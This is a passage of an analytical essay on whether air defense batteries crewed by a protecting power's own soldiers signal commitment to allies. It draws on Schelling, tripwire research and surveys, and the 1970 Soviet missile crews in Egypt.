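# Air defense batteries crewed by a protecting power's own troops as signals of commitment to allies

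## What a patron-crewed battery is and how it could signal commitment

A state can protect another from air and missile attack by supplying radars, launchers and interceptor missiles for the other state's forces to operate, or by sending its own soldiers to operate them there. The Soviet Union sent missile crews to Egypt in 1970. The United States has since sent crews to Turkey, Poland, Israel and the Gulf, and several European allies have sent them to Turkey and Poland. Every such deployment involves a patron, which sends troops to protect another state; a host state, which receives them; and a rival, which the patron hopes to deter from attacking the host state. A patron-crewed battery is an air defense unit that the patron's soldiers operate in the host state.

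The interceptors destroy incoming missiles and aircraft, and the soldiers who fire them may also deter attacks. If a rival believes that killing those soldiers, or even attacking the place they guard, would bring the patron into the war, it has a reason to hold back regardless of how well the interceptors work. Whether rivals believe this matters to any state that relies on a patron. It began to matter to the AI industry too in 2026, when Iran attacked some of the data centers that hold large numbers of AI chips (compute sites).

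Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally rather than on oneself. An essay in The American Interest, a foreign policy magazine, describes two basic methods. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes the attack itself likely to fail, so troops sent for this purpose have to survive and fight. The essay places tripwire forces under punishment. These forces are too small to stop an attack, but their deaths should bring their home state into the war. An air defense battery does not fit entirely into either category, because its interceptors serve denial, while any further deterrent effect from its crew would come through punishment.

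### The battery and its crew

Most of the cases since 1991 involve Patriot, a truck-mounted American system that the US Army first fielded in 1982. NATO's *Augmentation of Turkey's Air Defence* (2016) lists six components in a battery: a power plant, a radar, an engagement control station, launchers, an antenna mast for communications, and the interceptors. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes how they work together. The radar can follow more than 100 potential targets at ranges beyond 100 kilometers. Computers sort the tracks, check whether each one is friendly, and recommend what to shoot at. An operator in the control station then decides whether to fire. A launcher carries between 4 and 16 missiles, depending on the type, and can be ready to fire in less than nine seconds. The radar helps guide the interceptor in flight.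 Older interceptors explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 types, designed for ballistic missiles, hit it directly.

Patriot also has a fully automatic mode, but the Army no longer uses it because it led to friendly fire. Instead, a person in the control station decides on each engagement. In a patron-crewed battery that person is the patron's soldier, so the patron is, in a narrow sense, fighting the rival from the first shot.

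The control station is the only crewed part of a Patriot battery, and it normally holds three operators. According to the Army command that manages the system, quoted in an earlier Congressional Research Service brief on Patriots for Ukraine, a battery has about 90 soldiers, but only those three have to be present in combat. The others maintain, reload, supply and guard the equipment. A deployment abroad can need more people. In 2016, NATO put the number of troops for a single Patriot battery in Turkey at about 150.

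The area they protect is also small. NATO puts it at 15 to 20 kilometers against ballistic missiles, and the Congressional Research Service describes Patriot as primarily a point defense, meaning it protects a particular asset or location. One battery can cover an airbase or part of a city but not a country, so somebody has to choose what to protect, and a rival can see much of that choice. The choice is also easy to reverse. A soldier quoted by U.S. Air Forces Central, the American air command for the Middle East, said a battery can be moving in less than an hour and can engage threats within an hour of arriving somewhere else.

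The other relevant American system is THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). It has the same basic parts as Patriot (radar, fire control unit, truck-mounted launchers and interceptors), but it works only against ballistic missiles and intercepts them at higher altitudes and longer ranges. Patriot can then engage any ballistic missiles that get past THAAD, as well as the aircraft and cruise missiles that THAAD does not engage.

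### Selling, lending and sending

A patron can put a Patriot battery into a host state without risking its own soldiers, usually by selling it. A Congressional Research Service brief lists nineteen foreign governments that have acquired Patriot or for which the State Department has notified Congress of a proposed sale, including Germany, Japan, Qatar and Taiwan. The buyer trains its own crews, owns the equipment and decides when to fire. Sales are slow. According to press accounts cited in the brief, Switzerland was looking at a European alternative in March 2026, partly because its Patriots might arrive four to five years late.

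Whether a patron lends or gives a battery to a host state, the host's soldiers operate it. The patron keeps title to a loaned battery and can ask for it back, but it cannot ask for a gift back. The United States has given Ukraine Patriot systems since 2022, and Ukrainians operate them. This is a clear case of a patron that wanted to help a state shoot down missiles without putting its own troops under fire.

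When a patron sends a crew, the patron rather than the host decides whether to fire, and its own troops may die. The distinction can blur in practice, since foreign trainers and contractors often work near equipment that the host state operates. Sending a crew also ties up one of the patron's own batteries, which a sale does not. The US Army has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans three more by fiscal year 2031. A four-battery battalion with the newest radar and command system costs an estimated $1.79 billion to buy, or roughly $450 million a battery. A battery that guards an airfield in the Gulf is unavailable for Korea or Poland, and one of the Congressional Research Service's questions for Congress is whether current deployments leave other regions unprotected. Because batteries are so scarce, a rival can infer that the patron cares about the places where it sends them. How much the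 rival should infer is a harder question, which the theory addresses.

### Schelling's garrison

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966), gives the classic account of how troops who cannot win might still deter an attack. Schelling starts from the point that everyone expects a state to fight for its own territory. A threat to fight for someone else's is much less convincing, because the state may decide when the time comes that the place is not worth a war. Saying in advance that it will fight does not help much, so the state has to put itself in a position from which it cannot easily back out, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it, and leave the rival to decide whether there will be a clash.

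Troops on the ally's soil are one way of burning the bridge. When the US administration asked Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, its argument, as Schelling reports it, was that the troops would leave Moscow in no doubt that an attack on Europe would involve the United States automatically. Nobody claimed that they could hold off a superior Soviet army. West Berlin was the extreme case, with 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 counting the other allies, in a city deep inside East Germany. What could they do if the Red Army came? "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and in a way that guaranteed that the fighting could not stop there. He thought this made the city one of the most secure military outposts of modern times. (Later archival work casts doubt on whether Moscow ever meant to take it.)

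Two details of Schelling's argument bear on missile crews. The first is that a vague commitment leaves loopholes. Western troops physically occupied West Berlin, a tightly defined piece of ground, so any attack on it was an attack on them. The West's commitment to the integrity of Berlin as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret that commitment as not requiring force. They did, and Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected them to. The second is that even a firm commitment leaves open exactly what the patron will do. An assault on West Berlin would have started a process that neither side could be sure of controlling, and Schelling counted that uncertainty as part of the threat.

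Patrons often rush air defense crews abroad in the middle of a crisis, so the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 is a closer precedent in Schelling's chapter than the Berlin garrison, which stayed in place for decades. The ten or twelve thousand troops arrived in Lebanon before any Soviet move. Any significant Soviet intervention in the area would then have risked a direct clash with Americans, regardless of how well those troops could have fought. Schelling argues that pulling troops out under pressure is harder than never having landed them.

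### Tying hands and sinking costs

A deployment can tie a leader's hands and sink costs, two effects that Schelling treated as one and the political scientist James Fearon later distinguished in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader ties his hands by arranging to be punished later, typically by his own voters, if he fails to follow through. He sinks costs by spending now what he can't recover, such as the expense of mobilizing troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes the definitions. A sunk-cost signal is costly to send but does not change the relative value of fighting and giving in once a challenge comes, while a tied-hands signal raises the cost of backing down if the rival attacks and costs nothing if the rival does not.

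In Fearon's formal model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff, meaning that they never send one and then fail to respond. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands carries a higher risk of war. Both results arise because a signal persuades only if a state that was bluffing would have been unwilling to send it.

A patron-crewed battery does some of each. It certainly sinks costs, because the patron pays to move the unit and gives up its use elsewhere. Some of the costs are not strictly sunk, since they recur each month the battery stays. Quek calls such future payments installment costs, gives the upkeep of a foreign base as an example, and observes that they can have a weakness that sunk costs lack, because the sender may stop paying. A battery that can pack up within the hour has this weakness in full, so a rival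 willing to wait has to guess whether the crew will still be there next year.

A more serious problem with reading the battery as a sunk-cost signal of retaliation is that the battery is useful even to a patron that has privately decided never to go to war for the host state. Interceptors save lives, protect the patron's investments, and may keep the host state from starting a conflict on its own. If committed and uncommitted patrons would both send the battery, its arrival does not help a rival tell them apart. Sending it shows only that the patron cares enough to lend out a scarce unit, which takes far less commitment than fighting.

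The battery therefore signals commitment mostly by tying the patron's hands, making it harder to back down after an attack, and this depends on the crew rather than the hardware. A patron can write off a lost radar, but if it loses ninety soldiers, its public may want revenge and its other allies may doubt its promises to them. The patron faces this pressure only if the attack harms the crew, or if it has publicly said that it will retaliate for an attack on the host state even if the crew is unharmed. If it announces the deployment as purely defensive, it promises only to intercept attacks.

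Reiter (2025) disputes the idea that patrons send troops to tie their own hands. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, he counts tripwire troops among five hand-tying tools that Schelling and others described. He argues that governments avoid all five in practice because leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and want to keep the option of staying out. If he is right, a patron will send a crew only where it thinks it could lose some of them and still stay out of the war, and a rival that understands this should not read much into the crew's presence.

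### Who is supposed to notice

For deterrence, the most important audience is the rival. Schelling thought the 1955 congressional resolution on Formosa (Taiwan) was chiefly meant to impress the Soviet bloc and only secondarily to comfort Chiang Kai-shek. Air defense crews often serve more to reassure the ally, persuading it that the patron will help. The host state asks for them because it is frightened. The release from U.S. Air Forces Central, for example, describes the Patriots in the Gulf as "an indicator of the security partnership" with the Gulf states. A battery can thoroughly reassure a host state without changing the rival's estimate of retaliation, because the host state mostly wants to keep the missiles from landing.

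The third audience is the patron's public, which ties a leader's hands by threatening to punish a withdrawal. Voters who have never heard of the deployment are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning it, though they may soon hear of it if soldiers die. Leaders also have an incentive to describe the mission at home as small, safe and temporary. These assurances make it easier to bring the crew back after an attack, and rivals can read them in the patron's newspapers.

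### A simple model

To ask whether the crew adds anything, one has to separate its effect from that of the interceptors. Suppose that a rival is thinking about a missile strike on a site in the host state. Let V be what it would gain from the strike if nothing stood in the way, and d the share of that gain that the battery prevents. Let p be the chance, in the rival's own estimate, that the patron retaliates, and C the cost of that retaliation to the rival. The rival attacks if

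(1 − d)V > pC.

Denial depends on d and punishment on pC. The signal, if there is one, is the increase in p from crewing the battery with the patron's soldiers instead of the host state's. The numbers below are illustrative, with V set at 100 and C at 300.

| Situation | d | p | Gain, (1 − d)V | Expected cost, pC | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No battery | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
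| Host-crewed battery | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Patron-crewed battery | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 60 | No |
| Patron's troops, no interceptors | 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | Yes |

A host-crewed battery cuts the strike's value by more than half, but the strike is still worth making. If the patron's troops crew the same battery and their presence raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, the strike is no longer worth making. The same rise in p would not deter the strike without the interceptors, so deterrence in this example requires both the battery and the patron's crew.

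This is because interceptors let a less likely threat of retaliation deter the rival. With no battery, p would have to reach one in three before the rival gave up. With d at 0.6, a little over 0.13 is enough. A higher p also reduces the share of the gain that the battery has to prevent, from 70 percent at p = 0.1 to 40 percent at p = 0.2. This makes real cases hard to interpret, because when a rival leaves a defended site alone, the lack of an attack doesn't show whether the crew raised p or the interceptors were simply good enough.

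The model also treats d and p as independent, which is probably wrong. Good interceptors could raise p. Quek cites an argument that mobilizing troops ties a state's hands partly by improving its chances of winning, and a battery that shields the patron's bases in the region would likewise make it less painful for the patron to strike back and absorb the next attack. But good interceptors could also lower p, because if the battery stops nearly everything and nobody dies, the patron's leaders can call the defense a success and choose not to retaliate. Which effect is larger will depend on the case.

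### Why a missile crew is not a garrison

The jump in p from 0.1 to 0.2 was an assumption, and Berlin is the usual reason for making it. But a missile crew is exposed to attack in a different way from a garrison. An army could not have taken West Berlin without harming the troops stationed there. A missile crew may be several kilometers from the site it protects, and the launchers can stand apart from the control station, so a rival with accurate weapons can hit the site, and possibly some of the launchers, without harming any of the patron's soldiers.

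If it does, the patron has the kind of loophole that the West had when the Berlin Wall went up. It has lost no one and no ground, and the attack may be over in minutes. It can condemn the strike, send more interceptors and stop there. A rival that expects this has no reason to put p at 0.2 and may lower it to 0.1, as if the host state's own soldiers were in the control station. The strike is then worth making again, at 40 against 30.

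A rival that tries to avoid hitting the crew may still do so, because accuracy is never perfect. Suppose that p, the chance of retaliation, is 0.2 if the patron's soldiers die and 0.1 if they do not, and let q be the chance that the strike kills some of them. The rival's expected loss from retaliation is then 30 + 30q, and it holds back only if q is at least one in three. q was nearly 1 for an invasion of West Berlin. It could be very low for a few precise missiles aimed at a building five kilometers from the crew's quarters, and would be higher for a large salvo of inaccurate ones. The same crew might therefore deter an inaccurate salvo but do little to deter a precise strike.

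The rival could instead attack the battery first. Destroying the radar and the control station, which the rest of the battery depends on, would reduce d to zero. It would also kill some of the patron's soldiers, which on the figures above puts p at 0.2. But the gain would return to 100 against an expected loss of 60, so the rival would attack. The strike might fail, because the battery's interceptors would be defending it. Deliberately killing the crew might also enrage the patron far more than an accident would. To deter this kind of attack by punishment alone, though, p would have to reach one in three, more than three times its starting value.

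A patron can narrow the first of these gaps by housing its soldiers close to the site, so that a strike on either endangers both. This makes the commitment more like the one in Berlin, but it also puts the crew at greater risk to support a threat the patron may not want to carry out.

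## Tests of the tripwire idea in history and in surveys

Housing a crew beside the site it guards deters a rival only if the rival expects the patron to fight if the crew is killed. Political scientists have tested this idea mostly by studying ground troops, using Cold War archives and surveys of Americans, and most of their results cast doubt on relying on small forces. Hardly any of this research concerns air defense crews. Some of the findings still apply to them, but others depend on an army's ability to conquer territory, which missiles lack.

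### Deaths that did not lead to war

In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, Poast and Reiter (2021) doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would make the patron's public demand a war. The public may want to withdraw instead, as they think Americans did after losses in Lebanon in the early 1980s, in Somalia in the early 1990s and in Afghanistan by 2021. In October 1941, before the United States had entered the Second World War, attacks on two American destroyers in the Atlantic killed 126 Americans, more than the crew of a typical Patriot battery. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

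These cases refute the claim that deaths bring war automatically, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that deaths make it more likely. The Americans in Beirut and Mogadishu were peacekeepers, and the sailors of 1941 died at sea. None was guarding an ally that the United States had publicly promised to defend, so their deaths put less of the American reputation at stake than the deaths of a garrison in Berlin would have.

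A tripwire force can fail to deter even when the deaths of its troops would bring the patron into the war, because the rival may not expect the patron to fight. Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all attacked in the mistaken belief that the American or British public would accept the result rather than fight a long war. Poast and Reiter fear that China could make the same mistake, and they quote a Chinese admiral who said in 2018 that casualties are what the United States fears most.

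### Conquests too fast to stop

A rival may attack even when it expects the patron to respond. If the rival can overrun a territory before reinforcements arrive, it can dig in and leave the patron to choose between a long war and accepting the loss. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, and the Korean War is the best-documented case.

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin turned him down. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Kim asked again in early 1950, promising to win within days, and in April Stalin agreed, on the understanding that the Americans would have no time to organize a response. The invasion began in June. Poast and Reiter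 point out that when the first reports of American casualties reached Stalin, he urged the North Koreans to move faster. They conclude that the large contingent deterred him in 1949 because it could have fought, but the token force in 1950 failed to deter him because it could not have slowed the invasion.

This evidence is unusually good because it includes what the rival's leader asked about before he decided. But the American withdrawal both made a quick victory easier and suggested that Washington cared less about South Korea than before. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, gave a speech that appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed it as a smokescreen, and Stalin went on worrying about American intervention, although many people have blamed the speech for the war. Stalin seems to have thought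 that the Americans might well intervene but would arrive too late.

The few hundred Americans in Korea were also what remained after a withdrawal, and a rival would probably interpret the arrival of a crew during a crisis differently. The United States went to war for South Korea even though it had hardly any troops at risk there when the invasion began, so a tripwire was at most a small part of the reason it intervened.

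Belgium in 1914 is a weaker example of the same argument, because Britain had no troops there. The German war plan required the army to cross Belgium quickly, defeat France, and then turn on Russia before it finished mobilizing. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, already assumed that Britain would enter the war and expected its army to arrive too late to matter. A token British force, whose deaths would have guaranteed British entry, would only have confirmed what he already believed, though a large force might have upset his timetable. The Belgian chief of staff estimated that the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders. It had about 25,000 when the Germans attacked, and it fell just two days later than they had planned.

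This argument is counterfactual, and it gives more weight to the German generals than to the civilian leaders, some of whom cared a great deal about British neutrality. Still, Moltke's attitude shows a limit of any tripwire, since making retaliation seem more likely does little to deter a rival that already expects it and is willing to accept it.

### What Moscow wanted in Berlin

Schelling thought small forces had worked as a deterrent in West Berlin. Poast and Reiter reply that, according to declassified sources, Moscow did not want to invade the city, even during the crises of 1948–49 and 1958–61. Soviet and East German officials talked about keeping the East German economy alive, stopping people from leaving, and possibly closing off access to West Berlin. In the summer of 1961, the Warsaw Pact governments discussed how NATO might react if East Germany sealed the border. They did not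 discuss invading West Berlin, even as a contingency.

A post on the personal blog romeosquared.eu (2021) responded that nobody can know whether deterrence worked, because the attack might not have come anyway, and that American nuclear weapons surely backed the garrison. Berlin is a poor guide for smaller patrons, because the nuclear arsenal might have had the same effect without the 7,000 soldiers.

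The absence of an invasion plan is also hard to interpret, because governments don't spend much time planning attacks they consider hopeless. Soviet officials may have left an invasion out of their discussions because the garrison, and the weapons behind it, had made the idea absurd. The archival evidence is enough to reject the claim that Moscow prepared to attack and then changed its mind, but not to determine whether the garrison affected what Moscow was willing to consider.

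Reiter's 2025 book examines the patron rather than the rival. He finds that none of the three presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe to tie his own hands. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders saw that the deaths of their soldiers might drag them into an unwanted war, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely.

That evidence supports Reiter's view that leaders like to keep a way out. It also gives Schelling some support, because leaders who were certain they could ignore their soldiers' deaths would have had no reason to take precautions. Reiter thinks that states avoid tying their hands partly because some forms of it would work, although he adds that rivals often won't believe that a few deaths could set off a demand for revenge. A patron that wanted the same flexibility with a missile crew could spread its soldiers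 out or move them into shelters before an expected attack. This would be the right thing to do for the soldiers, but on Schelling's logic it would weaken the threat.

### What Americans say they would support

Surveys can directly test whether troops abroad make the patron's public more willing to fight, which is one link in the tripwire argument. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward have done most of this work. In an early study, which they described in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018), they recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and assessed whether the United States should intervene. The researchers randomly varied 15 characteristics of the scenarios to estimate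 the effect of each one separately, a method known as conjoint analysis.

| What the respondents read | Compared with | Approximate change in support for intervention, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the attacked country | No US troops | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops in the attacked country | No US troops | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the attacked country | No treaty | +5 |
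| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The presence of troops mattered less than the prospects and the cost of the war. Having ten times as many troops made no visible difference, which slightly favors small deployments, although even the smaller force in the scenarios was many times the size of a Patriot crew. More importantly, the troops were in the attacked country but had not come under attack. The survey therefore measured whether people feel more involved when their soldiers are nearby, whereas Schelling's argument was about what happens after those soldiers are killed.

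Musgrave and Ward tested the tripwire idea in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a preprint posted before peer review. They reasoned that a public might want to respond to an attack on its troops for revenge, or because it worries that other states will stop taking the country seriously. In two experiments, hypothetical attacks on American troops overseas raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted revenge better than concern for reputation. For their later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), they combined a conjoint experiment with vignettes, short stories whose details varied between groups of respondents. They concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

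Whether the patron retaliates for revenge or for reputation may affect how long it fights. A public that wants revenge may be content with one air strike on the unit that fired the missiles, but to protect its reputation for defending allies, the patron might have to keep fighting until the host state was safe. If revenge is the stronger motive, a rival that kills a missile crew should expect a response, but perhaps one short enough to withstand.

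An experiment by another political scientist, Michael Tomz, gave the tripwire idea a little more support. His respondents read about a president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved of him more strongly if the story mentioned that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. The president had made a public threat, so the deaths added to the disapproval he already faced for backing down. A patron that wants its crew's presence to make backing down harder would do well to state publicly beforehand what it will do if the crew comes under fire.

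These surveys are about hypothetical soldiers, and none of them measures what a rival believes. Real deaths come with names, photographs, and politicians who have an interest in stoking or calming the public's anger, so the estimates could be too low or too high. A modest effect could still matter, since a small rise in the chance of retaliation can be enough to deter a strike that good interceptors have already made barely worthwhile.

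### The case for small forces

Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, argues that small forces do tie the patron's hands and can deter a conventional war without any nuclear threat behind them. He thinks earlier scholars missed this for two reasons. Scholars of tripwires mostly had nuclear war in mind, where the patron is clearly able to retaliate and only its willingness is in doubt. Scholars of conventional war focused more on whether the patron could stop an invasion than on its willingness. Researchers have also tended to treat deployed troops as a sunk cost. By that measure, a small force looks like a weak signal because it costs little, regardless of how its deaths would affect politics at home.

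Slack's theory sets two conditions. First, the patron state's public must be nationalistic, so that the killing of its soldiers inflames it and forces the government to act. Slack regards nationalism as universal among modern states, so the rival understands this danger too. Second, the patron must be able to send larger forces after the war has begun. The rival then has to consider that it may lose its gains or face a grinding war whose outcome it cannot predict.

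Slack develops the theory through three cases. In Chad, France sent troops against a Libyan threat, withdrew them, and sent them back several times between 1978 and 1987. Slack chose this case because the French presence varied so much while the place and the rival stayed the same. Between 1980 and 1982, France withdrew and Libya won. France then drew what Slack calls a red line in the desert with Operation Manta in 1983, and relied on an airborne tripwire in Operation Epervier from 1986. Cyprus is his example of failure. Turkey invaded the island in 1974 despite the British forces there, which Slack attributes to Britain's inability to escalate. His third case is the Taiwan crises of 1950, 1954–55 and 1958, when the United States relied on ships and aircraft that could come and go. Reiter disagrees with him on this case, denying that American brinkmanship, meaning the deliberate creation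 of a risk of accidental war, prevented a Chinese invasion in 1954 or 1958.

Slack agrees with Poast and Reiter that a rival has to fear forces that could stop it. But Poast and Reiter think those forces need to be in place when the attack begins, while Slack thinks it is enough that they could come later. Korea supports Poast and Reiter. The United States had ample capacity to escalate in 1950, but Stalin approved the invasion because he expected it to be over before the United States could use that capacity. Slack's condition probably has to include how quickly the forces could arrive as well as how strong they are.

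His claim is also narrower than the title suggests. He expects tripwires to deter conventional war but not violent or nonviolent methods that do not "trip the wire", so a determined rival will look for those. In his account, the decisive step is the rival's uniformed soldiers killing the patron's uniformed soldiers. A militia that fires rockets on the rival's behalf avoids that step, as does a saboteur. A single missile salvo from the rival's own army is harder to classify, because it could openly kill the patron's soldiers without starting an invasion.

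### Which deployments reassure allies

In *Trivial Tripwires?*, Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg examine how allies, rather than rivals, view such forces. They sort deployments by how much resolve and how much capability each signals. Mastro's response, *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, lists the four types as tripwires, fighting forces, transient demonstrations such as a passing patrol, and offshore presences. Tripwires signal resolve but bring little capability, ships offshore bring capability but put less at risk, and fighting forces signal resolve and bring capability. The defense experts whom Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg surveyed in the Baltic states and Central Europe said fighting forces made them feel safest.

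Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's *Rethinking Reassurance*, a shorter piece on the proposal for a permanent American base in Poland, reverses Schelling's reasoning. It argues that allies who doubt a president's willingness to lose soldiers may fear that he will withdraw a token force as soon as a crisis begins. They might put more trust in weapons that expose few Americans to danger, such as armed drones or ships with air defense missiles, because he has less reason to withdraw them. Former Baltic officials told Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg that they valued American troops with something at stake and also wanted weapons to counter Russian airpower. A former Estonian undersecretary of defense said that advanced weapons make tripwire forces more effective.

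A patron can more easily leave a crew in place if the crew runs little risk, which reassures a host state that wants its interceptors to still be there next month. But a threat of retaliation is more credible if the crew is in danger, so a patron that protects its missile crew thoroughly may reassure the host more while deterring attackers less. This argument only partly applies to Patriot crews, because soldiers near a target on land run more risk than drone operators or, usually, a ship's crew at sea.

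Mastro makes three objections to the original classification. She argues that the danger to a force, not its size, determines whether it works as a tripwire, that one cannot judge a deployment's capability without looking at the enemy's, and that the assumption that transient operations carry little risk does not hold in Asia. All three matter for air defenses. A crew of ninety within reach of accurate missiles could be a more serious tripwire than a thousand soldiers in a quiet garrison. A Patriot battery's category also depends on the threat. It would be little more than a tripwire against Russian tanks in Estonia, but it is a fighting force against a handful of ballistic missiles.

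The surveyed experts come from countries that mainly fear a Russian invasion, so it is unsurprising that they rank large ground forces first. Governments that worry mostly about missiles would probably rank air defenses higher.

### Why defended places get attacked

Patrons send batteries where they fear an attack, which makes it very hard to learn from the record what the batteries achieved. Suppose that 20 sites each face a 50 percent chance of attack in a given year, and that 180 quieter sites each face a 5 percent chance. The patron puts batteries at the 20 threatened sites, which halves the chance of attack there. On average the rival then attacks 5 of the 20 defended sites and 9 of the 180 undefended ones, so the defended sites are attacked at five times the rate of the others even though the batteries halved their risk.

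In this invented example, the batteries prevented five attacks, yet the rival attacked 25 percent of the defended sites and only 5 percent of the others. Comparing only those rates could suggest that batteries attract missiles. Statisticians call this general problem selection. It also affects work such as Gartzke and Kagotani's *Being There*, which asks how the location of military power strengthens or undermines extended deterrence. Any statistical answer has to separate what the forces did from the reasons for putting them there.

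Selection can also mislead in the other direction. If Reiter is right about leaders' caution, they will send exposed crews mainly to places where they don't expect a serious attack. Those places will tend to stay peaceful, and the crews will get credit for it. The two biases may not cancel out.

Slack studies what scholars call immediate deterrence, in which the patron tries to head off an attack that already threatens. By then any earlier effort to discourage the rival has failed, so the rivals in his sample are more determined than average. A tripwire that failed against them might have worked against a more cautious government, which would not appear in the sample because it never came close to attacking.

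Some methods give better evidence than counting attacks. Following one place over time, as Slack does in Chad, keeps the geography and the rival constant. It does not entirely remove the selection problem, because patrons withdraw for reasons, and a rival may respond to those reasons rather than to the withdrawal. Musgrave and Ward avoid selection by randomly assigning who reads about troops, but their readers are Americans, and deterrence depends on how leaders in Tehran, Beijing or Moscow react. The most useful evidence is a record of what the rival's leaders asked and said before they decided, as in Stalin's exchange with Kim. Such records are rarely public for recent cases, so researchers can look at how the rival attacks, for instance whether it gives a warning or aims away from the crew, and at what the patron does when its soldiers die.

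### From ground troops to missile crews

The doubts about whether soldiers' deaths draw their country into war apply at least as much to air defense crews, because a missile that gets through may kill only a few soldiers. A leader who wants to stay out of the war can then easily call for calm.

The argument about quick conquests applies only partly to missile strikes. A strike is quicker than any invasion, and the patron's reinforcements can't undo the damage. In that respect it gives the rival an even better fait accompli than the one Stalin hoped for. But an army that seizes territory also gains ground to defend, which makes the patron's counterattack harder. A rival that fires missiles gains no such advantage. It has fewer missiles left, its launchers may have revealed their positions, and the patron can hit back as easily as before.

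Respondents in the surveys turned against intervention mainly when they expected many casualties or a probable defeat, as they might in a new ground war in Korea. A retaliatory air strike usually risks far fewer losses, so the public might accept retaliation for a missile attack more readily than the surveys suggest. If it did, though, the low expected losses would explain much of its willingness, and it might accept the same strike when only the host state's soldiers had died.

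Poast and Reiter accept that better-equipped contingents, as well as larger ones, can deter if they shift the local balance of power. Interceptors shift the balance against missiles, at least until they run out. On this reasoning, a patron-crewed battery deters because it can defeat an attack, and a host-crewed battery of the same quality should deter nearly as well. Slack's theory predicts a larger difference between the two if the patron can follow up with more forces. In his cases, those forces were an army that could deny the rival its territorial aims. A missile crew would need to be backed by strike aircraft, or by more interceptors than the rival has missiles.

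A good air defense crew can make a missile attack safer for the side that launches it. No ground tripwire has this effect; the garrison in Berlin, for example, could not have made a Soviet assault safer for Moscow. When Iran struck an American base during the war of June 2025, it chose one that it knew missile defenses were guarding, and it left American warships in the Persian Gulf alone. *Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) cites this as an example of careful escalation control. A rival that wants to be seen to strike back without starting a larger war may prefer a well-defended target, because the interceptors make it less likely that anyone will die.

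## Soviet missile crews in Egypt, 1970

For air defense crews, the nearest equivalent to Stalin's exchange with Kim is a series of conversations in Washington in the spring of 1970, when Israel had to decide whether to bomb Egyptian missile sites with Russians inside them. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, explained Israel's thinking to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, whose office kept notes. Rabin was also asking for American aircraft, so he had a motive to make the Russians sound frightening.

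### Why Moscow sent its own crews

Israel had held the east bank of the Suez Canal since the 1967 war. In March 1969 Egypt began the campaign of shelling and raids known as the War of Attrition, and Israel replied largely from the air. In January 1970 Israel's new American Phantom jets started bombing military targets deep inside Egypt, some near Cairo. Kissinger told Nixon that February, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that the Israelis were destroying Soviet-supplied air defense positions along the canal almost as fast as they appeared. They could also reach targets almost anywhere in the Nile Valley.

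Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, went secretly to Moscow in late January to ask for help. According to Israel Hayom, an Israeli newspaper, he threatened to turn to the United States if he did not get it, as he had the previous autumn. An American intelligence estimate of March 5, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, concluded that Egypt's main shortages were of advanced weapons and, above all, people who could run an integrated air defense, and that any significant improvement in the short run would almost certainly require Soviet personnel.

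Egypt could not run the defenses without Soviet crews, so Israel could not infer from their arrival alone that Moscow would retaliate for attacks on them.

Historians disagree about when Moscow made the decision. The traditional account treats it as a response to the deep raids. 'The Russians are not coming', a study of Israel's intelligence failure, instead dates it to the summer of 1969, months before the raids began. It describes how Israeli analysts kept believing that the Soviet Union would stay out, despite information to the contrary. 'Zero-Hour for the Bears' (2006), which relies mostly on Russian sources, also traces the idea to 1969 and argues that Moscow's motives were at first global and only later local. Rabin accepted the traditional explanation. When Kissinger asked him in April, he said it was not wrong to think that the raids had brought the new missiles to Egypt. But he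 may not have known what Moscow had been planning.

If the revisionists are right, the raids may only have hastened a deployment that was already coming, and the Soviet Union had plenty of time to warn Israel openly but chose not to.

### A deployment in disguise

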